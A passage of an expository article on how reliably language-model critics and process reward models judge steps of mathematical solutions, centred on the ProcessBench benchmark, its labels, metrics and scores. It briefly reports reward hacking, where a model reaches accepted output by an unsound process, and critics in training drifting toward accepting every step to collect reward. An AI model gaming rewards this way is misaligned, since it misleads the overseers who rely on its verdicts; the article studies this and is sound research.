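# How Reliably Large Language Models Judge the Steps of Mathematical Reasoning

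## What it means to judge a reasoning step, and how a critic is scored

A large language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its working before it gives an answer. Step-level judging means deciding whether each step of that working is right. A *step* is one segment of the solution, usually a paragraph, that receives its own verdict. Both people and other language models can judge steps, and researchers now use the models' verdicts to train new models and to pick the best of several solutions. A language model that judges steps is a *critic* (papers also say "judge" or "verifier"), and the model or person who wrote the solution is the *solver*, or "generator".

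Checking only the final answer against a key takes much less work, but it passes every solution that reaches the right number by a wrong route, and there are many of these on hard problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians read solutions by open models of 2024. Among solutions with a right answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of solutions to the hardest Olympiad-level problems. Proofs have no final answer to compare. Judging steps also matters for safety. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) compares a right answer on bad reasoning to reward hacking, where a model produces acceptable output by an unacceptable process that the output does not reveal.

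Critics are needed because people can't read all the mathematical reasoning that models write. Labelling 200 solutions for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took more than 500 hours of expert labour, or about two and a half hours each. A computer can check a proof in a formal language, but models typically write in ordinary prose, with its ambiguities and skipped steps, as *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) points out.

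A *prompted critic* is a general-purpose model that receives the problem, the solution with its paragraphs numbered, and an instruction. In ProcessBench, for example, the instruction is to give the number of the paragraph where the earliest error occurs, or −1 if there is none. The critic can write out its reasoning at any length before it answers.

A *process reward model*, by contrast, has learned to do one thing, which is to put a number on each step. In the construction that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used, the engineers take a language model that can already solve mathematics problems, remove the part that predicts the next word, and fit a small layer that outputs a score at the end of each step. Then they train it on labelled steps. The score usually depends only on the problem and the solution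 so far. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) gives the reason: a search procedure wants to score a half-written solution before anyone has seen how it continues. Turning such a score into a verdict takes a cut-off, and somebody has to choose it. (An *outcome reward model* gives one score, after the last step.)

### The cosine of 568 degrees

One item from ProcessBench shows most of the difficulties. The problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solver, a small open model named Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote five steps, numbered from 0:

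- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: therefore n = 28.

The identity in step 2 is false because it omits a minus sign. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. For example, cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos 28° is about +0.88. The identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ) would have worked, giving n = 360 − 208 = 152. The human label marks step 2 as the error, and a prompted critic, the 2024 reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, identified the same step. It accepted steps 0 and 1 but reached no immediate verdict on step 2. It then tested the identity at θ = 30°, where the two sides are √3/2 and −√3/2.

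Steps 3 and 4 are harder to label than step 2. Step 3 is true on its own, since cos(−28°) equals cos 28°. Step 4 follows from the earlier steps, but its conclusion is false. A grader who asks whether each statement is true will accept step 3 and reject step 4. A grader who asks whether each statement follows from the previous ones will accept both. A grader who asks whether each step belongs to a correct solution of this problem will reject both.

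Researchers follow two main conventions for labelling the steps after an error. Zheng and colleagues use the *first-error task*, in which a single number marks the first error and later steps are not judged. They report that PRM800K, a large public set of human step labels from 2023, does the same in its second-phase test set, where solutions stop at the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also defines its labels by the position of the first error. Pandit and colleagues instead label every step, and count a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from one. They explicitly reject "error carried forward", the examiners' practice of giving marks for valid work that follows an early mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gets a similar result by labelling prefixes, meaning the solution up to a given point, because once a prefix contains an error, every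 longer prefix does too.

The choice affects scores. A critic that flags only step 2 of the cosine solution gives a perfect answer in the first-error task. Under the rule that errors spread, steps 2, 3 and 4 are all wrong, so the same critic has caught one of three. The spreading rule also gives more weight to solutions that go wrong early, because one slip early in a long solution can add a dozen flawed steps to the total.

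Labellers also differ on what an error is. Pandit and colleagues count a true claim without sufficient support as a wrong step, as it would be in an Olympiad. Yeadon and colleagues, who work on physics solutions, do not mark a plausible claim as false just because the solver left out the derivation. They also let a solver try an approach and drop it, as long as the solver says nothing false along the way. Zheng and colleagues take a position between these two, treating a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. The same critic could therefore look lenient on one dataset and harsh on another. Even when experts agree on a rule, they often disagree about which step is the first wrong one.

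### Sound steps and promising steps

So far, a good step has meant a sound one. Many process reward models instead learn from labels that indicate whether a correct final answer is still likely after the step.

The attraction of these labels is that they need no human readers. Cut the solution off after step t, let a solver finish it K times, and compare the K final answers with the key:

chance of success after step t ≈ (continuations that end in the right answer) / K

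Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation. Some use the fraction of continuations that succeed as the label, while others label the step good if at least one continuation succeeds. Zhang and colleagues used K = 8.

In the cosine example, the two meanings can easily disagree, because the label for the same step depends on which solver continues from it. A strong solver continuing from step 2 may notice that cos 208° is negative, go back, and finish with 152. If it does so often, step 2 gets a high label despite its false identity. If a weak solver continues from step 1, which is correct, and makes a mistake every time, step 1 gets a low label.

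In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two meanings differ in practice by comparing chance-of-success labels from seven solvers of different sizes with the human labels in PRM800K. The two kinds of label agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. Larger solvers did no better than small ones. Agreement was 61.0% for a 14-billion-parameter model and 65.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which fits their explanation that capable solvers can reach the right answer even after a bad step. When they had another language model discard the continuations that succeeded by explicitly correcting the step in question, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%.

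A critic can be good at one of these jobs and poor at the other. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different labels and tested each version in two ways. In one test the critic chose among eight solutions to a problem, and only the final answer of its choice counted. In the other it had to find the first wrong step in the ProcessBench solutions. The version with 860,000 chance-of-success examples got 65.9% of the chosen answers right and scored 40.1 at finding errors. The version with 264,000 human-labelled examples got 64.9% and 56.5. (The error-finding score is the balanced F1, defined below.)

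The one-point difference in choosing answers is small, and neither version beat a plain majority vote among the eight solutions, which scored 66.2%. The comparison also puts the chance-of-success version at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the test multiplied the scores of all the steps, and Zhang and colleagues themselves found that such models choose better when only the last score counts. The sixteen-point difference in finding errors is harder to explain away. The gap is wider on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, where a version trained on Math-Shepherd, another public set of chance-of-success labels, identified the wrong step 3.8% of the time, against 38.2% for the version trained on human labels.

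Chance-of-success labels can still be useful for training a solver, though they don't identify which line of a proof is false. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue that to help a solver find more right answers, a step's reward should measure progress, the change in the chance of success from before the step to after it. A solver exploring a problem may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps on its way to the answer, and a reward for soundness would discourage them. They also show that the choice of solver used to continue the solution matters, because a very strong one succeeds after any step, good or bad, so its chance of success shows no progress. With a better-matched solver, their critics made search more than 8% more accurate than outcome reward models did, and training about six times more sample-efficient.

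Both meanings are still used under the same name. In May 2026, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* defined the score as the correctness of the step, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* defined it as the probability of a correct final answer. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, add that when a long solution revises earlier work, a checker of individual steps can flag a different step from the one after which the right answer can no longer be reached. In some of the wrong solutions they studied, the right answer could still be reached from every point they tested.

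In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared judged importance with measured importance to test whether a critic can tell from the text which steps mattered to the outcome. To measure importance, they took solutions by small Qwen3 models to school and competition problems, restarted the solver 50 times from each step, and counted how often it reached its original answer, right or wrong. They counted a step as consequential if it shifted that frequency by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, two self-checking remarks look almost alike, but one left the frequency unchanged while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

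Only about 2% of steps in the main test were consequential, and the critics were poor at picking them out. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.02, the best prompted critic reached a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Critics that Du and colleagues trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on solutions with a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% of it on solutions with a right one. Results were even worse when importance was defined as progress toward the correct answer. All the critics were open models of modest size, so a frontier model might do better. The study also doesn't measure soundness. A step can be logically indispensable and still have no measured importance, because the solver would have reached the same answer without it.

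### The measures

Scoring a critic means comparing its verdicts with labels from human experts. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match the labels. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 steps are correct, a critic can reach 90% agreement by accepting every step without checking any.

The remedy is to keep the correct and the flawed steps apart:

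- *Acceptance rate* = correct items that the critic accepts / all correct items.
- *Detection rate* = flawed items that the critic flags / all flawed items.
- *Location accuracy* = flawed solutions in which the critic names exactly the first wrong step / all flawed solutions.

An item can be a step or a whole solution. Location accuracy applies to the first-error task and cannot exceed the detection rate for whole solutions. For example, a critic that answered "step 3" on the cosine problem would have detected that the solution was flawed but failed to locate the error.

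Two summary measures combine the rates. Write A for the acceptance rate and D for the detection rate, or for location accuracy in the first-error task:

- *Balanced accuracy* = (A + D) / 2.
- *Balanced F1* = 2 × A × D / (A + D).

The second formula is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either rate is low. Pandit and colleagues named it balanced F1 to distinguish it from the usual F1 score, which combines the detection rate with *precision*, the share of the critic's flags that are right.

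*Cohen's kappa* starts from raw agreement and subtracts what the two graders' label frequencies would produce by chance:

- *kappa* = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is raw agreement and c is chance agreement.
- c = (share the experts accept × share the critic accepts) + (share the experts flag × share the critic flags).

For the critic that accepts everything, the agreement expected by chance is c = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Raw agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. The table compares this critic with three other invented ones. All four judge the same 100 steps, of which 90 are correct and 10 are flawed.

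| Critic | Raw agreement | Acceptance rate | Detection rate | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Cautious: flags 3 steps, all flawed | 93% | 100% | 30% | 65% | 46% | 0.44 |
| Thorough: catches 8 flawed steps, wrongly flags 9 | 89% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% | 0.53 |

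The thorough critic scores lower than the one that accepts everything on raw agreement, but higher on balanced accuracy and kappa. Balanced F1 gives the coin 50% and the cautious critic 46%, even though the coin's verdicts are worthless and all of the cautious critic's flags are correct. A low balanced F1 shows that one of the two rates is low, but the verdicts may still be informative. On a plain accept-or-flag task, balanced accuracy is a better guide to whether they are, because a critic that scores 50% flags correct and flawed steps equally often, so its verdicts give no information about whether a step is correct.

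That 50% benchmark is too high for the first-error task, where a guesser has to name the right step. On nine-step solutions, a critic that says "no error" half the time and otherwise names a step at random has an acceptance rate of 50% but a location accuracy under 6%, so its balanced accuracy is 28% and its balanced F1 is 10%. Pandit and colleagues treat 50% on both rates as random guessing even for this task, so a critic they place below random guessing may still be far better than an actual guesser.

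Kappa changes with the share of flawed steps. If the thorough critic judged 50 correct and 50 flawed steps, still accepting 90% of the correct ones and catching 80% of the flawed ones, its kappa would rise from 0.53 to 0.70. Precision, the share of flags that are right, also depends on this mix. On the original 100 steps, only 8 of the critic's 17 flags are right, so a person following them up would spend more than half of the effort on correct steps. Neither balanced measure reflects this low precision.

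The remaining terms concern the critic itself:

- *Self-consistency* = items on which the critic returns the same verdict every time / all items that it judges repeatedly.
- *Solving ability* = right answers / attempts, when the critic has to solve the problems itself, averaged over the problems.

Naik and colleagues ask the critic for a verdict three times and require all three to match. This is a strict test, because a critic that gives its usual verdict nine times in ten, independently each time, returns three identical verdicts only about 73% of the time. Self-consistency also doesn't measure correctness, since a critic that accepts everything scores 100%. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures solving ability by having each model attempt each problem 64 times and checking the final answers.

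A *capability threshold* would be a level of solving ability below which a critic's verdicts carry little information. It has no formula, but it would be visible in a plot. As solving ability increases, balanced accuracy on an accept-or-flag task would stay near 50% and then start to climb. If accuracy climbs steadily from the beginning, there is no threshold, and weaker solvers are just less accurate critics.

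### Which way is positive?

Few papers use the names above. Most report true and false positives and negatives, but they disagree about whether "positive" means correct or flawed. For Xie and colleagues, a false positive is a wrong step that gets a good label, while for Naik and colleagues it is a correct proof that the critic rejects. A reader who applies one definition to the other paper will mistake a lenient critic for a harsh one, or the reverse.

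| Source | "Positive" means | Acceptance rate appears as | Detection rate appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | correct | true positive rate | true negative rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | correct | true positive rate | true negative rate |
| Yeadon and colleagues | flawed | specificity | sensitivity, or recall |
| Naik and colleagues | flawed | 1 − false positive rate | 1 − false negative rate |

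Zheng and colleagues report accuracy on "correct" and "error" samples. Accuracy on correct samples is the acceptance rate, and accuracy on error samples is location accuracy, because a critic earns credit only for identifying the exact step. Their F1 is balanced F1. In the first-error task of Pandit and colleagues, the true negative rate is also location accuracy, which Yeadon and colleagues call exact localization.

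Zhou and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the key, whatever the reasoning, so their figures need one more adjustment. A critic that rejects a solution because it reached the right answer through a false step loses credit in their experiments, though the same verdict would earn credit in ProcessBench.

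## ProcessBench: finding the first error in 3,400 solutions

Most papers that propose a step-level critic report its score on ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues released this benchmark in December 2024, with results for 25 models from that year. It contains 3,400 solutions for the first-error task, in which an answer of −1 means "no error".

### Construction

The problems come from four public test sets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain competition problems, with the last two the hardest. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Each paragraph counts as a step, but some models put every equation on its own line while others ran a whole argument together. Zheng and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct redo the paragraph breaks in every solution. It altered the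 content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they removed any solution whose final answer had changed.

Half of the solutions in each set have a right final answer and half a wrong one. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, who had passed an examination, looked for the earliest error in each solution. Even they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so they received the reference solutions, which the critics didn't get.

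Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth joined and then a fifth, until three people had given the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. During annotation, they discarded about 30% of all solutions. The benchmark therefore covers solutions on which experts can agree, and they concede that it may under-represent the hardest problems.

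| Set | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | Expert votes matching the final label (flawed solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 3.5% | 90% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 18.8% | 87% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 32.2% | 85% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 51.8% | 83% |

The fourth column shows the paper's best-known finding. Of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer, 259 contained a wrong step, compared with 7 of the 200 from GSM8K. The share of such solutions rose with difficulty for every solver. A critic that approved every Omni-MATH solution with a right final answer would be wrong about slightly more than half of them.

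The last column follows from the published agreement rates. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that survived, 47.8% needed three readers, 25.6% needed four and 26.6% needed five. The average share of readers who voted for the final label is therefore

0.478 × 1 + 0.256 × 3/4 + 0.266 × 3/5 ≈ 0.83.

This makes the experts look more consistent than they were, because each vote helped to set the label and the discarded solutions are left out. Still, it gives a rough idea of how high a critic's location accuracy could reasonably go. A critic that matched the labels on 95% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions would agree with the experts' majority far more often than the experts themselves did.

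### The scores of 2024

The overall score is the plain average of balanced F1 on the four sets, so the 400 GSM8K solutions weigh as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH. These are the 2024 results for open models that Zheng and colleagues prompted as critics:

| Family | 7–8B | 14B | 32B | 70–72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 11.1 | – | – | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.1 | – | – | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | 58.0 |
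| Qwen2 | 13.6 | – | – | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32.6 | 52.2 | 49.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 19.9 | – | – | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.7 | 37.8 | 56.1 | – |
| QwQ-Preview | – | – | 71.5 | – |

Two proprietary OpenAI models, whose sizes are not public, scored 61.9 (GPT-4o) and 87.9 (o1-mini).

Larger models were generally better critics, but Qwen2.5's balanced F1 fell from 52.2 at 14 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion, a drop that has a lot to do with the measure. Averaged over the four sets, the 14B model located 38% of the errors and accepted 84% of the correct solutions, while the 32B model located 34% and accepted 96%. Balanced F1 depends more on the lower of the two rates, so it favors the 14B model, whereas balanced accuracy favors the 32B model by about 65% to 61%. The 32B model was more lenient, and it's hard to call it worse without knowing what it will be used for.

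The kind of model mattered as much as the size. QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. QwQ beat every 70B and 72B model in the table. On flawed solutions, o1-mini located the first error 88.9% of the time on GSM8K, 83.5% on MATH, 80.2% on OlympiadBench and 74.8% on Omni-MATH. On the first three sets, its accuracy was within about five points of the rate at which the experts agreed with the labels.

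### Two opposite ways to fail

Low scores at 7 or 8 billion parameters can come from nearly opposite behaviour. On the MATH set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 96.8% of the correct solutions but located only 14.8% of the errors. Llama-3.1-8B located 41.9% of the errors but accepted just 2.7% of the correct solutions. Their balanced F1 scores work out as follows:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 2 × 14.8 × 96.8 / (14.8 + 96.8) = 25.7
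- Llama-3.1-8B: 2 × 41.9 × 2.7 / (41.9 + 2.7) = 5.1

The Qwen critic found the first error in about 88 of the 594 incorrect solutions and wrongly reported errors in about 13 of the 406 correct ones. The Llama critic found the first error in about 249 of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 11 of the correct ones.

Neither critic is usable as it stands. Filtering solutions with the Qwen critic would keep most of the flawed ones, while filtering with the Llama critic would discard nearly everything, good or bad. The Llama critic's verdicts are still somewhat informative. Flawed MATH solutions have 6.8 steps on average, so a critic that picked a step at random would be right about one time in six. Llama-3.1-8B was right more than twice as often as that, and almost as often as Llama-3.3-70B, which located 43.3% of the errors while accepting 94.6% of the correct solutions. The small model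 can't tell whether a solution is flawed, but it would be a fair guide to where the error is if someone already knew there was one.

A weak critic's size alone doesn't determine whether it accepts or rejects too many solutions. Qwen2-7B accepted 13.8% of the correct MATH solutions, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted 98.3%. The much larger Llama-3-70B also accepted nearly every solution and located only 13.0% of the errors.

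Training alone can make a critic lenient. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained critics by rewarding verdicts that matched automatic labels. In one of their label sets, 70.2% of the steps were labelled correct, so a critic could earn most of the reward by accepting every step. Their early critics drifted towards doing so. The researchers fixed this by discarding "correct" examples until the two labels were equally common.

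### Finding an error and reporting it

A critic also loses the point when it gives no readable answer, even if it judged the solution correctly. The scores above don't separate these failures from misjudgements. For open models, some don't affect the scores at all, because Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight replies. They also published scores for a single reply, produced by always taking the most likely next word.

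Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is the clearest case. With eight votes, it accepted all the correct GSM8K solutions and located 7.7% of the errors. With one reply, it accepted only 20.2% of the correct solutions and located no errors. Most of the single replies probably had no usable index. If they had all contained a step number or −1, the critic would have named a step in four fifths of the correct solutions, and it would surely have located a few errors by luck in the flawed ones. Voting raised its score on correct solutions because one readable −1 among eight replies can be enough for the vote to accept a solution.

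Format trouble also affects larger models. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 71.5 with eight votes and 49.1 with one reply, a loss of 22 points, while Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 3. This difference matters for the original paper's claim that QwQ was competitive with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's 61.9 came from one reply.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, prompted several open reasoning models to check solutions from the two hardest ProcessBench sets. A substantial number of replies contained no verdict that a program could extract. Some models put the verdict in the wrong format, and some tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution. Others reached their length limit or got stuck in a loop, trying one way of checking after another. For a 14B model, accurate replies were mostly under 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while inaccurate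 ones clustered around 7,000 to 8,000. Changing a few words of the instruction moved some scores by 3 or 4 points.

Most of this was curable. Khalifa and colleagues collected 1,000 written checks by QwQ-32B-Preview, keeping only those that were short enough, followed the format and agreed with human labels on every step. They trained each critic on these. Unreadable replies became much rarer for every model except QwQ itself, and the scores of all the models rose. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points, so it must have started below 30. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics. They can teach it to deliver a verdict, and a good part of the small model's failure was presumably of that kind. (Khalifa and colleagues appear to score one overall label for each solution or part of a solution, which is easier than naming the step, so their scores don't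 belong in the tables here.)

That experiment is also one of the few to prompt a critic with under 3 billion parameters on these problems. The smallest model that Zheng and colleagues prompted has 7 billion. They tested a smaller process reward model, Skywork-PRM-1.5B, which scored 36.4, higher than the prompted Qwen2.5-7B.

A critic that gives a readable answer can still miss the error or name the wrong step. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, measured how often each happened with a critic that sees a solution only up to the step it is judging. The critic flagged an error in 87% of cases, locating the first error in 49.2% and naming some other step in 37.6%. It missed the error altogether in the remaining 13.2%. When they let the critic read the later steps as well, the share of misplaced errors fell to 15.7%. They think this is largely because a step that looks like a mistake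 is sometimes a detour that the solver uses later.

### Why the first process reward models did worse

In 2024, three process reward models scored lower than most prompted general-purpose models with 14 billion parameters or more. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, an early process reward model, averaged 31.5, and two from the group RLHFlow averaged 28.4 and 26.6. On hard problems they came close to guessing. On OlympiadBench, one of the RLHFlow models located 8.2% of the errors and accepted 43.1% of the correct solutions.

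Zheng and colleagues blame the chance-of-success labels used to train these models. These labels vary with the solver, so they may not carry over to solutions by other models. They are least reliable on hard problems, where solvers often reach the right answer through a false step.

There is good evidence for this diagnosis. The 7B model that scored 56.5 was trained on the human labels in PRM800K, after Zheng and colleagues had removed the problems that also occur in ProcessBench. A model from the same Qwen2.5-Math family scored only 28.9, although it was trained on far more examples, 445,000 with Math-Shepherd labels. In 2025 *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* presented a 7B process reward model trained on chance-of-success labels, which were kept only where a language model's verdict on the solution agreed with them. This model reached 73.5, still without writing any reasoning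 before its scores.

A badly placed cut-off does not explain the poor scores. Two of the 2024 models, made by Skywork, output a score for each step, and Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K. When they used the best cut-off for the 7B version on each set, its OlympiadBench score rose from 22.9 to 27.1, which is still poor. Choosing the cut-off on the test data also inflates a critic's score a little. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* similarly chooses cut-offs for some of its comparison models by their score on the MATH set.

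Label quality was still the main obstacle in September 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low score for a model trained on automatically guessed step labels. The paper's own method did better, but the 7B model from 2025, trained on a large number of step labels, still scored higher overall.

These models are also at a disadvantage because they have to judge immediately. They can't first test an identity at θ = 30°, as QwQ did with the cosine problem.

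### How far training moves the size limit

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to reason before judging. For each step of a solution, the critic writes an analysis and then a short Python program that tests the step. It gives its verdict after it is given the program's output.

The training set was small, at 23,000 examples, and all the problems came from MATH. To label a step, Zhao and colleagues estimated the solver's chance of success before and after it and took the ratio:

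progress = (chance of success after the step) / (chance of success before the step)

A step counted as good if the ratio was at least 0.8. Requiring a ratio of at least 1, meaning that a good step could not leave the solver worse off, lowered the 7B critic's score from 75.2 to 72.3. A larger model, QwQ-32B (the 2025 successor of the Preview version), wrote the analyses and programs for the critic to imitate. Zhao and colleagues then compared the ratio labels with a language model's verdicts and discarded any solution in which the two differed on a step, which removed about half of the candidates.

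The resulting critics scored 57.3 at 1.5 billion parameters, 75.2 at 7 billion and 77.6 at 32 billion. When they checked each solution eight times and pooled the verdicts, the scores rose to 63.4, 80.5 and 82.6. With one check per solution, the 1.5B critic, which fits on a phone, did about as well as the prompted Llama-3.3-70B had done in 2024 with eight. With eight checks, it passed GPT-4o's 61.9.

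Most of the gain came from the written reasoning. A 7B version trained on the same data but answering only yes or no scored 60.0. A version trained on the analyses without programs scored 78.8 with eight checks, and the complete version scored 80.5.

The GPRM critics of November 2026 judge each step with access to the later steps of the solution and their own earlier verdicts. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained two critics, called FARE, on 2.5 million judging tasks of several kinds. In each round, the model attempted a task four times and was then trained on one of the attempts that reached the right verdict. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a model check every solution 16 times and used the majority verdict on each step as the label, without human labels or an answer key.

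| Trained critic | Size | Score | With eight checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepWiser | 1.5B | 36.3 | – |
| GenPRM | 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GPRM | 4B | 74.3 | – |
| StepWiser | 7B | 61.9 | – |
| GenPRM | 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| FARE | 8B | 63.5 | – |
| ScalePRM | 14B | 67.5 | – |
| GPRM | 14B | 75.8 | – |
| FARE | 20B | 84.4 | – |
| GenPRM | 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |

The two 1.5B critics in the table score 21 points apart, so a small critic's starting model and training data matter a lot. GenPRM started with a model that could already reason at length and trained it to imitate a 32B critic. StepWiser started with an ordinary Qwen2.5 model and trained it using only chance-of-success labels.

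A critic can also improve without imitating a stronger one. In one run, Rahman and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to label the training data for a critic built on the same model. The trained critic scored 65.1, whereas Qwen2.5-14B had scored 52.2 in 2024 when prompted. The larger FARE critic also learned from its own attempts, and gained more than 10 points over the 73.9 scored by its starting model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20B. Pooling verdicts seems to help because a critic's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. When Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves, the majority verdicts of their 32B labelling model matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

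When Rahman and colleagues also gave the labelling model the correct final answer, the model trained on its labels scored slightly lower (66.4, against 67.5 without the answer). They attribute this to the labeller relying on the answer, accepting flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejecting sound steps in those that didn't.

Training greatly reduces the size a critic needs to be, but does not remove the limit. A trained critic with somewhere between 4 and 20 billion parameters can match prompted models several times its size. The gain from training shrinks as models grow. The prompted QwQ-32B scored 83.7, higher than GenPRM-32B did even with eight checks, although GenPRM-32B had learned from QwQ's examples. The best 1.5B critic scores about 18 points below its 7B counterpart.

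Retraining can also change the kinds of mistakes a critic makes while barely changing its score. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes further training meant to make a 7B process reward model stricter. On the MATH set, the share of errors it located rose from 67.0% to 72.6%, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 91.1% to 82.0%, so it wrongly flagged about twice as many. Balanced F1 was 77.2 before and 77.0 after, so a person choosing between the two versions by F1 alone would miss this change.

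### What a calculator can catch

An exact arithmetic checker can find slips of arithmetic without a language model. Su and Su (2026), in *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback*, ran one over all 3,400 ProcessBench solutions. Their program extracted 91,940 candidate expressions and could evaluate 2,217 of them as equations between numbers. Of these, 2,095 were true and 122 were false.

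The false equations occurred in 69 solutions, 5 of which the experts had passed as correct. Among the other 64, the first false equation was in the step the experts had marked as the first error in 26 solutions, after it in 34 and before it in 4. One of those 4 also had a false equation at the first error, so the checker could have caught the first error in 27 of the 2,221 flawed solutions, or 1.2%. Only one of the 27 was from GSM8K, the set with the simplest arithmetic.

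The figure applies only to this checker, which can't parse variables, units, approximations or products written without a multiplication sign. It would skip the false cosine identity, for instance, because the identity contains θ. Software that could handle algebra would catch more errors, but someone would still have to translate the solver's prose into equations. It would also miss unwarranted assumptions and misread problems, because these errors don't appear as false equations.

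A solution may also state a false equation deliberately, for example to reject it in a proof by contradiction. Su and Su had Qwen2.5-7B decide which false equations the solver asserted as true, and the number of alerts fell from 122 to 24. False alarms on correct solutions fell from five to one, but 15 of the 26 well-placed alerts also disappeared. In one case, the model classified 168 = 2³ × 7 as a quotation, although the solver had presented it as a prime factorisation (the right side is 56).

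GenPRM's programs are more flexible than this, since the critic writes a new one for each step, but running them added little. The 7B critic scored 80.5 when it ran its programs, 79.9 when it wrote them without running them, and 79.3 when it wrote none.

### Does the benchmark still separate strong critics?

By October 2025 the scores at the top had bunched together. Xu and colleagues tested several newer models with their own prompt:

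| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.2 | 64.0 | 51.5 | 48.2 | 56.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79.3 | 79.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 83.8 | 87.0 | 80.6 | 77.1 | 82.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 89.6 | 87.6 | 80.8 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| FARE-20B | 89.8 | 87.8 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.4 | 89.5 | 80.6 | 76.9 | 84.6 |

GPT-5 and the much cheaper GPT-5-nano score about the same on the two hardest sets, but Xu and colleagues found a large gap on JudgeBench, where a critic has to pick the better of two answers and keep that choice when their order is swapped. GPT-5 scored 84.9% and GPT-5-nano 59.7%. With 3,400 solutions, chance can move an overall ProcessBench score by about a point in either direction, so the three highest scores (83.5, 84.4 and 84.6) are too close to rank reliably.

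GPT-5 also scored below the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024. The three-point gap does not necessarily mean that critics got worse, because the two scores come from different prompts, and Khalifa and colleagues saw a difference of about that size from rewording an instruction. The labels probably also limit how high a critic can score. The experts' individual votes matched the final label on only 83% to 85% of the flawed Olympiad-level solutions, and a critic that disagrees with the majority about where an argument first goes wrong gets no credit, even if its answer is defensible.

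Work in 2026 has mostly used ProcessBench to compare small trained critics, which still have plenty of room to improve on it. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared their GPRM critics with GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, and gave no score for any current frontier model. The solutions in ProcessBench are also becoming dated, since they all came from open models from 2024 or earlier. The same critics do much worse on Hard2Verify, where frontier models wrote the solutions and the problems require Olympiad proofs.

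## Fifteen models checking one another: how solving ability limits a critic

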